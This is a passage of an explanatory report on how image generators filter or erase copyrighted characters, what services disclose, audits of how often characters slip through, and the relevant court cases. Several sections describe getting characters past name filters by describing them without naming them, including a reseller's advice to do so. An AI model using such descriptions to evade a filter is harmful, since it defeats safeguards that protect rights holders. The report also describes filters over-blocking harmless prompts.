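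Users who download the model could remove an add-on. Seo and colleagues therefore add a small amount of noise to the model and train the add-on to repair the damage, so that removing the add-on makes the pictures worse. Too little noise would leave the model usable without the add-on, while a hundred times more than they chose damaged the model beyond repair.

They also erased 515 concepts, including 114 characters, from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. For the large tests, people compared pictures from the original and edited models without being told which concepts were supposed to disappear. This is a fairer test for characters than an automatic score, and there is no standard detector for characters like the one for celebrities. But the precise figures above are only for celebrities, and 50 is far fewer than 2,072, so they don't show how reliably the method erases 430 characters.

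The add-on recognises characters only by the embeddings of their names, so the frozen image model may well still draw Mario from an indirect anchor, which is a prompt that evokes him without naming him.

### What it costs to add one character

Adding Spider-Man to a forbidden list takes seconds, whether the list holds words, embeddings or descriptions. Erasing him from the model used to take much more computing time, but that time has fallen sharply.

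| Method | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Kumari and colleagues | About 5 minutes per concept |
| Forget-Me-Not | About 30 seconds per concept |
| Fuchi and Takagi | About 10 seconds per concept |
| *SPEED* | 5 seconds for 100 concepts |

The times come from different computers and models, so only the large differences mean much. At five minutes each, removing 430 characters one after another would take about 36 hours, compared with less than half a minute at SPEED's rate.

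Checking the result now takes longer than making the edit. Suppose a company generates 20 pictures of each of 50 related characters to check that erasing Spider-Man hasn't harmed them. At Playground v2.5's 5.1 seconds per picture, all 1,000 would take 85 minutes. The company would have to repeat the check after each new edit, because an edit that leaves Batman intact could still harm him in combination with the next one. Adding a line to a word list can also block harmless prompts, but it can't make any picture worse.

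A list is also easier to correct. If the company gets a licence for Spider-Man, it deletes his entry. If it has fine-tuned him out of the model, it has to go back to an earlier version and redo all the other erasures, or keep a separate version for licensed customers. If the model is available for download, every user needs the new version, and copies of the old one remain in circulation.

Erasure has one advantage in speed, because a direct edit adds no work when a user enters a prompt, while a detector has to check every prompt. But the time saved is small, since Latent Guard needed only about 35 milliseconds even in its slowest set-up. For a company that runs its own service, a list is therefore the easier way to handle new names. Erasure makes more sense for a downloadable model and a fairly stable set of famous characters, where the company can take time to test before release.

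## What commercial services do, and how often characters still appear

Most companies that run image generators say they block some prompts, but few explain how their filters recognise a character or how often one gets through. Much of the public information comes from outsiders, such as researchers, businesses that resell access to the models, and firms that audit them. The latest audit, from October 2026, covered 15 models, and each drew a protected character at least once from a prompt that didn't name it.

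### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 described in some detail how ChatGPT rewrote prompts. Outsiders can't tell from the later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 how many prompts for Mario get through, or whether the checks treat a description of him the same way as his name.

Bria, which sells image models to businesses, states in *Enterprise-Grade Safety and Transparency by Design* that it trains its models only on licensed data. It still offers developers a check that flags prompts related to intellectual property. This is a sensible precaution, since CommonCanvas-XL-C drew famous characters despite its licensed training data. Flagging a prompt instead of refusing it presumably lets the developer decide what to do with it.

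Midjourney discloses far less. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, worth one point each. The center gave Midjourney 14 points in its December 2025 *Midjourney Transparency Report*. At least two of those points were for indicators that don't apply to the company. For example, it got the point for recommending safeguards to outside developers because it has no outside developers.

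Midjourney states in its guidelines that it "will block some text and image inputs automatically" and may ban users who break the rules. The rules quoted by Stanford CRFM forbid adult content, gore, hateful images and pictures for political campaigns, among other things. None mentions copyrighted characters. The closest is a rule against reposting other people's creations without permission, which applies to what users share rather than what the model draws.

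Several of the missing disclosures would help outsiders judge a character filter:

- **How often it acts.** Midjourney publishes no figures on how many prompts it blocks or how many users it bans.
- **What people ask for.** It gives no breakdown of its prompts by type. Such figures could show what share of prompts seek a character, which determines how many of a detector's flags are wrong.
- **What users complain about.** It accepts feedback but publishes no summary, so there is no count of people who believe it refused a harmless request.

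Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps. Midjourney has no public API, which would let a program send prompts directly. It also forbids automated use and limits each person to one account. Testing 50 characters with 20 prompts each would mean entering 1,000 prompts by hand or breaking the rules, and Midjourney has no published policy that protects researchers who break them in good faith.

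*Latent Guard* reported in 2024 that Midjourney appeared to use a word list, but that was an outside judgement and doesn't show that the list includes characters. Companies may also have legal reasons to keep quiet about their filters. *The (Media) Empire Strikes Back*, by lawyers at the firm Sterne Kessler, argues that Midjourney's efforts to block other improper content backfired in the film studios' lawsuit against it.

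### What a reseller sees

Scenario, a platform that offers several companies' models, gives its customers an outside comparison of the models' filters in *Content Policy & Copyright*. The document lists named characters from Marvel, DC, Nintendo and Disney among the most common reasons for a block.

According to Scenario, Google's Gemini and Imagen are the most restrictive models on its platform and block many references to characters and brands, even when the user only wants the style. For example, they might block a prompt for a kitchen in the colours of a Mario game. A filter that reacts to names could explain this, but so could a cautious language model.

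ByteDance's image model, Seedream, is more lenient. Scenario reports that it still blocks many Western characters but is more flexible with anime and game art styles. That could mean its forbidden list covers Hollywood characters better than Japanese ones, but Scenario may only be describing requests for a style that don't name a character.

These are a reseller's impressions, without counts. They are useful mainly because Scenario has a practical reason to be accurate. Its customers will notice if a model refuses prompts that Scenario described as acceptable.

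The reseller also advises blocked users to describe a character or brand instead of naming it. This is reasonable help for someone whose harmless prompt was refused, but it is also a way to get an indirect anchor past a name filter. Since a reseller recommends it, it probably often works.

### The VN.ai audit

In October 2026, VN.ai, a start-up that checks generative AI for copyright violations, released the first of its planned quarterly reports, which ranked 15 popular image and video models. Midjourney v8.1 came last because it reproduced Hollywood studios' characters more often than its competitors did. The results appear in Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian trade site's summary of an article in the Hollywood publication Deadline.

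In the audit, Midjourney put a well-known character in an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drug use, for 37% of text prompts. VN.ai calls this measure brand safety. The 37% is not the share of prompts that produced a copyrighted character.

Midjourney's compliance rate depends on how many of the prompts asked for an unsuitable scene. If all of them did, it produced one in just over a third of cases. If only half did, it complied about 74% of the time. Фильм Про doesn't explain how VN.ai chose its prompts or judged the pictures, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users would get such images.

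It also can't be compared directly with the audit's highest reported figure, 55% for the Chinese video model MiniMax H3, because that figure is for videos made from a picture the user supplied. Such a picture can show the model a character that the text never mentions. A user could attach a picture of Mario and type "make him ride a bicycle", and a check on the wording alone would miss the character. This is a growing problem for prompt filters. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips with a single request, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

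The finding that all 15 models drew an unnamed character at least once sounds damning, but one failure is a low bar. Suppose each model draws an unnamed character from just 1% of prompts. With 100 prompts, a given model would fail at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A model that fails on 1% of attempts has a 0.993 probability of failing at least once in 500 prompts. If all 15 models failed at that rate, there would be about a 91% chance that every one of them failed at least once. Finding a failure in every model therefore shows that none of the filters blocks every attempt, but it doesn't distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 50% one.

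In tests from March 2026, Hoag and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the prompts without a character's name produced protected content. This is the better estimate of the rate because they published how they chose the prompts and scored the images. In both studies, characters often appeared even when the prompt left out their names.

VN.ai has a commercial interest in finding violations because its likely customers are companies that worry about them. The audit is still worth considering, especially as its results fit with independent work, but the ranking would be more convincing if someone without that interest reproduced it.

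These failures were already known in early 2024, when Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* reported that the leading image generators would reproduce copyrighted characters and show them in scenes the copyright owners would hate. Nelson Chu, VN.ai's founder, blames marketing incentives and argues that popular characters attract users and get them to pay. He expects this to change as some developers adopt stricter standards and the rest have to follow.

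### ByteDance before and after the studios' letter

ByteDance is the best available case for checking whether pressure from studios changes what a model draws. Knapp (2026) reports in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026. The studios were worried about ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which could generate film characters and the likenesses of famous actors.

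By 17 February, ByteDance had promised stronger safeguards, according to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, which also reported that the company had put the model's worldwide release on hold. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. On 17 August it signed a memorandum of understanding with the MPA. Such agreements are often not legally binding.

The agreement covers both Seedance and Seedream, which people use through TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the creative platform Dreamina. ETtoday's *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites Reuters, says the two sides will keep working together on safeguards as the technology develops. ByteDance told the press that its newer models already had stronger protection, but ETtoday doesn't describe how that protection works.

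Two tests suggest that the protection had some effect. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports on a study in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use the studios' intellectual property. VN.ai found that Seedance had improved noticeably since the studios' demands, although version 2.5 was among the 15 models that drew unnamed characters.

The improvement is probably real, because ByteDance had a strong reason to make it and both tests suggest it. Its size is unclear. Measuring it well would require running the same prompts through versions 2.0 and 2.5, once with names and once with descriptions, and including harmless prompts to see whether the newer version just refuses more prompts of every kind.

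The agreement can't explain much of the change, because ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 more than two weeks before signing it. The letter and the legal threats are a more likely cause. If so, characters whose owners have less power to threaten a company may be little better protected than before. Nintendo, for instance, is not an MPA member, so the new safeguards may not cover Mario as well as they cover Spider-Man.

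### Characters without a studio behind them

The Gruffalo, a monster from a British picture book, belongs to this less protected group. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*, from November 2026, reports that Axel Scheffler is considering legal action after seeing AI-generated pictures of the character in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest. The pictures show that at least one generator can draw him recognisably, but they don't show how often the large services allow it.

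The Gruffalo is still famous in many countries. A company is less likely to have a truly obscure character on its list, but its model is also less likely to have been trained on the few hundred pictures it probably needs to draw one. The characters most at risk are therefore probably the moderately known ones, which have thousands of pictures online but whose owners have no legal department that writes to image companies. The tests described so far mostly leave these characters out, because CopyCat used 50 popular characters and VN.ai's ranking concerned the studios' characters.

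### How permission changes the list

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, it at first allowed protected characters unless their owners opted out. Groups that represent film studios, including the Motion Picture Association, quickly objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*.

The alternative is to block every protected character unless the owner has given permission. The difference matters most for owners who have never contacted the company:

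| Rule | Owner has objected | Owner has said nothing | Owner has granted a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed unless the owner opts out | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Blocked unless the owner agrees | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The opt-out rule is much easier to implement. The company adds a character to the list when a request arrives, and each entry has a known name and owner. But people like Scheffler have to make the requests, and they may not find out that a service can draw their characters until the pictures are already circulating.

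Asking permission first protects those owners, but no list can contain every character that belongs to someone. The service would also need a detector that recognises characters nobody has reported, such as the language model that He and colleagues tested. Such a detector will also flag characters the company has paid to use, so it needs a separate list of exceptions.

Suppose a service has a licence for Elsa but not for Mario. A prompt for Elsa on a bicycle would then pass through several steps:

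1. The detector flags the prompt and names the character.
2. The service finds Elsa on its list of licences and lets the prompt through unchanged.
3. The image model draws her.
4. The check on the finished picture recognises her, consults the same list and releases the picture.

If the company forgets to update the last check, the user waits and gets no picture. If a prompt asks for both Elsa and Mario, the service has to remove Mario and keep Elsa, which a system that assigns only one character to each prompt can't do.

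A licence may also come with conditions. A studio that allows pictures of its princess is unlikely to want pictures of her smoking cannabis, so the filter has to check what she is doing as well as who she is. VN.ai's brand safety figures would be relevant because they measure this kind of failure. Without a licence, the simplest way to avoid such pictures is to block the character altogether.

### Harmless requests that services refuse

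There is much less published evidence on refusals of harmless prompts than on characters that get past the checks. OpenAI's figures from March 2025 don't cover characters. The closest figures that cover them come from research systems, such as He and colleagues' two detectors, not from commercial services.

On Scenario, a request fails quickly if the service rejects the prompt or an uploaded picture. If it rejects the finished picture or video, the request may fail when the progress bar is almost full. Scenario refunds the cost in both cases, except for Grok models.

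The companies also don't tell users which word or part of a picture caused the block, so users have to guess. Scenario suggests removing words for weapons and violence as well as names. In one case it describes, a customer had to replace "swinging axes" and "spike traps", which sound like ordinary video game obstacles. If a prompt contains words like these and also describes a copyrighted character, the user can't tell which to change.

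Checks on the finished picture can also be wrong. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) used pictures related to Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario to test models that accept both text and images. Human annotators had selected a balanced mix of infringing and harmless pictures. The models caught most of the infringing ones, but had a high rate of false alarms because they tended to classify ambiguous pictures as infringing.

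A service that used such a model as its last check would probably block many original superheroes who wear capes. Newer models may well make this mistake less often. But companies also have an incentive to block too much, because letting Batman through may bring a legal complaint from a studio, while blocking an original superhero usually only annoys a customer.

If the service named the character it had detected, the customer could correct a misunderstanding or point to a licence.

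## What copyright law asks of a prompt filter

Copyright infringement depends on the picture an image generator produces, but a prompt filter checks the words a user enters, so a filter can work as designed and still let an infringing picture through or block a lawful one. The main US test case, the film studios' lawsuit against Midjourney, has not yet produced a ruling on what a filter must do. In 2024, a Chinese court ordered a company to filter prompts until a particular character stopped appearing.

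### When a drawn character infringes

US copyright can protect a character separately from the films or comics it appears in. The federal appeals court that covers California, where the studios sued, set out a three-part test in *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about the Batmobile. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The third requirement rules out stock figures such as a cheerful plumber.

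Copyright protects a character's features in combination. Nintendo doesn't own red caps or moustaches, but it can object to a picture that combines enough of Mario's features.

The owner also has to show that the new picture is substantially similar to the protected work. Federal courts in California assess this in two stages. First, they compare specific features objectively, leaving out ideas and stock elements. Then the jury decides whether an ordinary person would find the overall impression similar. Neither stage has a numerical threshold like the 0.7 in He and colleagues' lookup detector.

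Direct infringement doesn't require intent, so if the prompt "videogame, plumber" produces a recognisable Mario, leaving out his name is not in itself a defence. But a recognisable Mario can be lawful, for instance in a parody that qualifies as fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed uses. The DETECT score in the CopyCat tests is therefore only a rough measure of legal risk.

### One name, several Mickeys

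A list of names is a poor test of what copyright protects, because a single character's features can enter the public domain at different times. US copyright in films from Mickey Mouse's era lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication, so features he gained in later films stay protected longer than those in his earliest ones.

| Version or feature | First published | Free to use in the US from |
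|---|---|---|
| Mickey in *Steamboat Willie*, without gloves | 1928 | 2024 |
| White gloves | 1929 | 2025 |
| Sorcerer's costume from *Fantasia* | 1940 | 2036 |

When He and colleagues wrote in 2024, white gloves were a fair sign that a picture showed a copyrighted version of Mickey Mouse. They no longer are, though Mickey's later designs remain protected. A company that wrote a filter rule based on the gloves in 2024 and never updated it would now block some lawful pictures.

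If "Mickey Mouse" is on the forbidden list, the filter blocks every version. If the company removes the entry, the image model will probably draw a modern Mickey, since most pictures of him online are of modern versions. A better list would have a separate entry for each version, with an expiry date, and the service would still have to check the finished picture. Disney also holds trademarks in Mickey, which could matter even for the 1928 design if someone's use of it suggested that Disney had made the product.

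Other names cause similar trouble. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) lists films featuring Loki, but Marvel has no copyright in the Norse god. The studios' list ties each character to particular registered works, such as the 1937 film of *Snow White*, which comes much closer to the legal question than a bare name does.

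### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025. It was the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). Warner Bros. filed its own suit on 4 September, and the court combined the two in November (Brooklyn Law School, *When AI Draws Batman*).

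The studios object to the training, but they focus more on the pictures the generators produce. Earlier suits against AI developers mostly concerned training on text. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out that the studios' approach has a disadvantage, because every picture differs from the original and they may have to argue similarity and fair use for each one separately.

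Many of the studios' examples involve simple prompts. One user got Yoda by typing "yoda". Warner Bros. also cites prompts that name no character, such as "classic comic book superhero battle", according to *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP*. If the court accepts this evidence, a filter that only looks for names would leave Midjourney exposed to liability.

Disney and Universal point to Midjourney's existing moderation in their argument against it. When a prompt asks for nudity or violence, the service replies that its "AI Moderator is unsure about this prompt". The studios argue that a company able to block those pictures could also block Darth Vader. They propose that Midjourney reject prompts that request their characters and screen the finished images, and they say that competitors already do both.

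They also say they warned Midjourney by letter. Disney's letter named characters including Spider-Man, Groot and Buzz Lightyear, and Universal's named Shrek and the Minions. By their account, Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter but sent nothing further, and it never answered Universal. Midjourney released a new version of its model in April 2025.

The studios want damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, however many pictures users made of it. For 100 infringed films, that would be at most $15 million. The studios put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at $300 million. The injunction they seek could matter more, because it would bar the company from offering its image service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". Georgetown Law suggests that such an order would force at least a temporary shutdown.

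### Midjourney's answers

Midjourney's main defence is fair use. In its *Defendant’s Answer to Complaint* (2025), the company argues that training is a "quintessentially transformative" use because the model extracts statistical patterns from pictures instead of republishing them. It relies on two June 2025 rulings in which judges found training language models on books highly transformative.

Those rulings help Midjourney less when the output is a picture of Darth Vader. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of the rulings Midjourney relies on, the plaintiffs didn't claim that users had received infringing text. The judge noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users to stop such text, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

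The US Copyright Office takes a similar view in its pre-publication report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. It lists blocking prompts and screening outputs among the possible guardrails. One of the four fair use factors is how much of a work the developer copied, and the Office concludes that this factor may weigh less heavily against a developer who effectively limits the model's ability to output protected material. A filter that blocks "Mario" but not "videogame, plumber" may not be effective enough to qualify. Guardrails affect only part of the fair use analysis, and the report doesn't bind courts.

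The copyright scholar Matthew Sag spoke to Fortune (2025) about Disney's now-collapsed licensing deal with OpenAI. He expects the limit on fair use to depend on whether models reproduce substantial portions of their training works in "everyday operation". By that standard, a few pictures that researchers obtained with carefully designed prompts would matter less than what ordinary subscribers get.

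Midjourney also argues that its users are responsible, and it told the court that it can't actively police tens of millions of them. The studios say that Midjourney makes the pictures itself. They claim secondary liability, which means liability for someone else's infringement, only in case the court decides that the users make the pictures. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, says that a user may change a picture before using it, so the output may not be the final work. But those changes don't undo a copy that the company has already made and displayed.

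The company also says the studios should have sent takedown notices with the addresses of specific images, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects online services from paying damages for material their users store there, provided they promptly remove infringing items once they know of them. According to Brooklyn Law School's analysis, a service doesn't lose this protection through general awareness of infringement, but it does if it knows of specific infringing items and fails to act.

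This system suits YouTube better than an image generator. A stolen clip that YouTube removes is gone until someone uploads it again, but Midjourney's model can draw another picture of Shrek within a minute of the company deleting one. To do much good, a notice would have to name the character, as the studios' letters did. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers a company that generates the pictures itself. The law seems a weak defence for new pictures, though it may have more force for old ones in Midjourney's public gallery.

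Finally, Midjourney accuses the studios of "unclean hands", alleging that they use its service and train AI on other people's work themselves. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data about their use of AI but rejected broader requests (Law360, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Midjourney asked for a review two weeks later. It argued in its filing that any such training by the studios would be evidence that the industry considers the practice fair use (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*).

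### The Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling

Midjourney gained a new argument in March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over subscribers who shared songs illegally. Before the ruling, a company could be liable for contributory infringement if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

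The Supreme Court now requires intent for contributory copyright infringement. As Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains, the copyright owner has to show that the company actively induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Midjourney can draw many pictures that infringe nothing, so it will be hard to prove that the service is tailored to infringement, and the dispute is mostly about inducement.

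In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory claim without a trial. It argued that a service isn't liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims that a service intentionally promoted infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. In August, Midjourney answered that the studios had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement.

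The studios' best evidence that Midjourney encourages infringement is its public gallery, the Explore page. They say that searching it for "Shrek" or "Princess Elsa" brings up pictures of the character, and that the page shows the prompts behind its pictures. Those prompts help other users make similar pictures. Still, a gallery is a less blatant form of encouragement than an advertisement. In a separate suit, the studios accuse the Chinese company MiniMax of marketing its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket".

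Other courts have reached different results in early rulings. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) reports that Midjourney is following a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI. But Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a contributory infringement claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA that survived. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so a surviving claim has not yet been proved.

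Even if Midjourney won this motion completely, it would still face the claims of direct and vicarious infringement. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to control an infringement and profits directly from it. In a case against Meta, another court treated vicarious liability as a separate category that remains after *Cox*, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026). The studios' argument about moderation fits the vicarious claim best because it is about control.

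PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney's motion was still pending on 17 October 2026. The latest order it reports, from 29 September, requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images, videos and captions used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The experts could then count how often each character appears and see which words accompany it. If thousands of captions link "superhero battle" with Batman, Midjourney will find it harder to claim that it did not expect him to appear in its images.

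### What courts and regulators elsewhere expect

On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a Chinese website that generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, when users asked for him. The site's operator bought access to another company's image model rather than training its own. The court found that the images infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character, and awarded 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

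By the time of the hearing, the operator had begun to filter keywords, and a plain request for Ultraman no longer worked. But the name of one Ultraman, Tiga, still produced pictures of him. The court ordered the operator to extend its filtering until normal use of prompts related to Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar pictures. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the operator had done no training.

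This standard depends on the result, so adding one word to a blocklist isn't enough. It is also limited to normal use, which probably excuses a company when someone works hard to get around the filter. It is unclear whether "a silver and red giant who fights monsters" is a prompt related to Ultraman. If it is, the company needs to detect descriptions of the character or check the finished picture.

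Courts in Hangzhou later heard a case about a platform where users shared small add-on models, including one trained to draw Ultraman. They held the platform liable for contributory infringement because it should have known about the infringement and had not taken the necessary measures. The ruling suggests that Chinese companies may have to act before a copyright owner complains, at least when the character is famous and the platform makes money from such models.

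European cases have dealt less with filters. In November 2025, a court in Munich held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce song lyrics. If courts apply the same reasoning to pictures, Midjourney's argument about its users would be weak in Germany. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim against Stability AI over the outputs of Stable Diffusion, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, and no court ruled on whether blocking them was enough.

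Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs advised in 2024 that a provider is less likely to be liable if it takes measures against outputs that resemble existing works, and more likely if it knows of the problem and does nothing. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, commits signatories to appropriate and proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs. Neither document sets a maximum error rate for filters.

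### Does a filter reduce liability or prove control?

The legal risk of having a filter depends on the legal claim brought against the company. A company might conclude from the Midjourney case that any filter is dangerous, because it proves that the company can control its pictures.

| Claim | What the studios must show | Effect of a nudity filter | Effect of a character filter |
|---|---|---|---|
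| Direct infringement | Midjourney itself made infringing copies | Little | Fewer infringing pictures |
| Contributory infringement | Midjourney intended users to infringe | Shows ability, but not intent | Evidence against intent |
| Vicarious infringement | Midjourney could control the infringement and profited from it | Evidence of control | More evidence of control, but less infringement |

The risk is real for vicarious infringement, but removing the nudity filter would hardly reduce it. Midjourney also runs the model, chooses the training data, receives every prompt and can ban users. It would have these powers without any filter, and the studios cite them as well.

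A character filter could also create evidence of knowledge. Putting Spider-Man on a forbidden list suggests that the company knew its model could draw him, and records of blocked prompts show how often people asked for him. But a company that has received letters from Disney already knows its model can draw such characters. After *Cox*, knowledge alone isn't enough for contributory infringement.

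The Supreme Court considered missing filters before *Cox*, in its 2005 *Grokster* decision on file sharing. Because other evidence showed that the companies promoted piracy, the Court treated their lack of filtering tools as further evidence of intent, but it said that failing to filter would not be enough on its own to establish liability. Midjourney's lack of a character filter therefore matters most if the court hearing its case finds that the Explore page encouraged infringement. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks copyright controls would make Midjourney less like Grokster and more like Sony, whose video recorder the Supreme Court found lawful in 1984.

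A filter can block most infringing pictures without reducing the number of works infringed, which is the basis for statutory damages in US law. Suppose it stops 98% of the pictures of 100 characters, each from a different film. If at least one picture of each character still gets through, the number of infringed works is still 100. But a serious attempt to block the characters would be good evidence that the infringement wasn't wilful. US law normally caps damages at $30,000 per work and raises the cap to $150,000 for wilful infringement, so the maximum for 100 works would be $3 million, or $15 million if the infringement was wilful.

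On balance, filtering characters should lower a company's legal risk, since the studios cite competitors that do so as the example to follow. The studios want the court to require "appropriate" measures but don't define them. If the court adopted a standard like Guangzhou's, a filter that only checks a list of names would probably not meet it, because prompts that don't name a character can still produce it.
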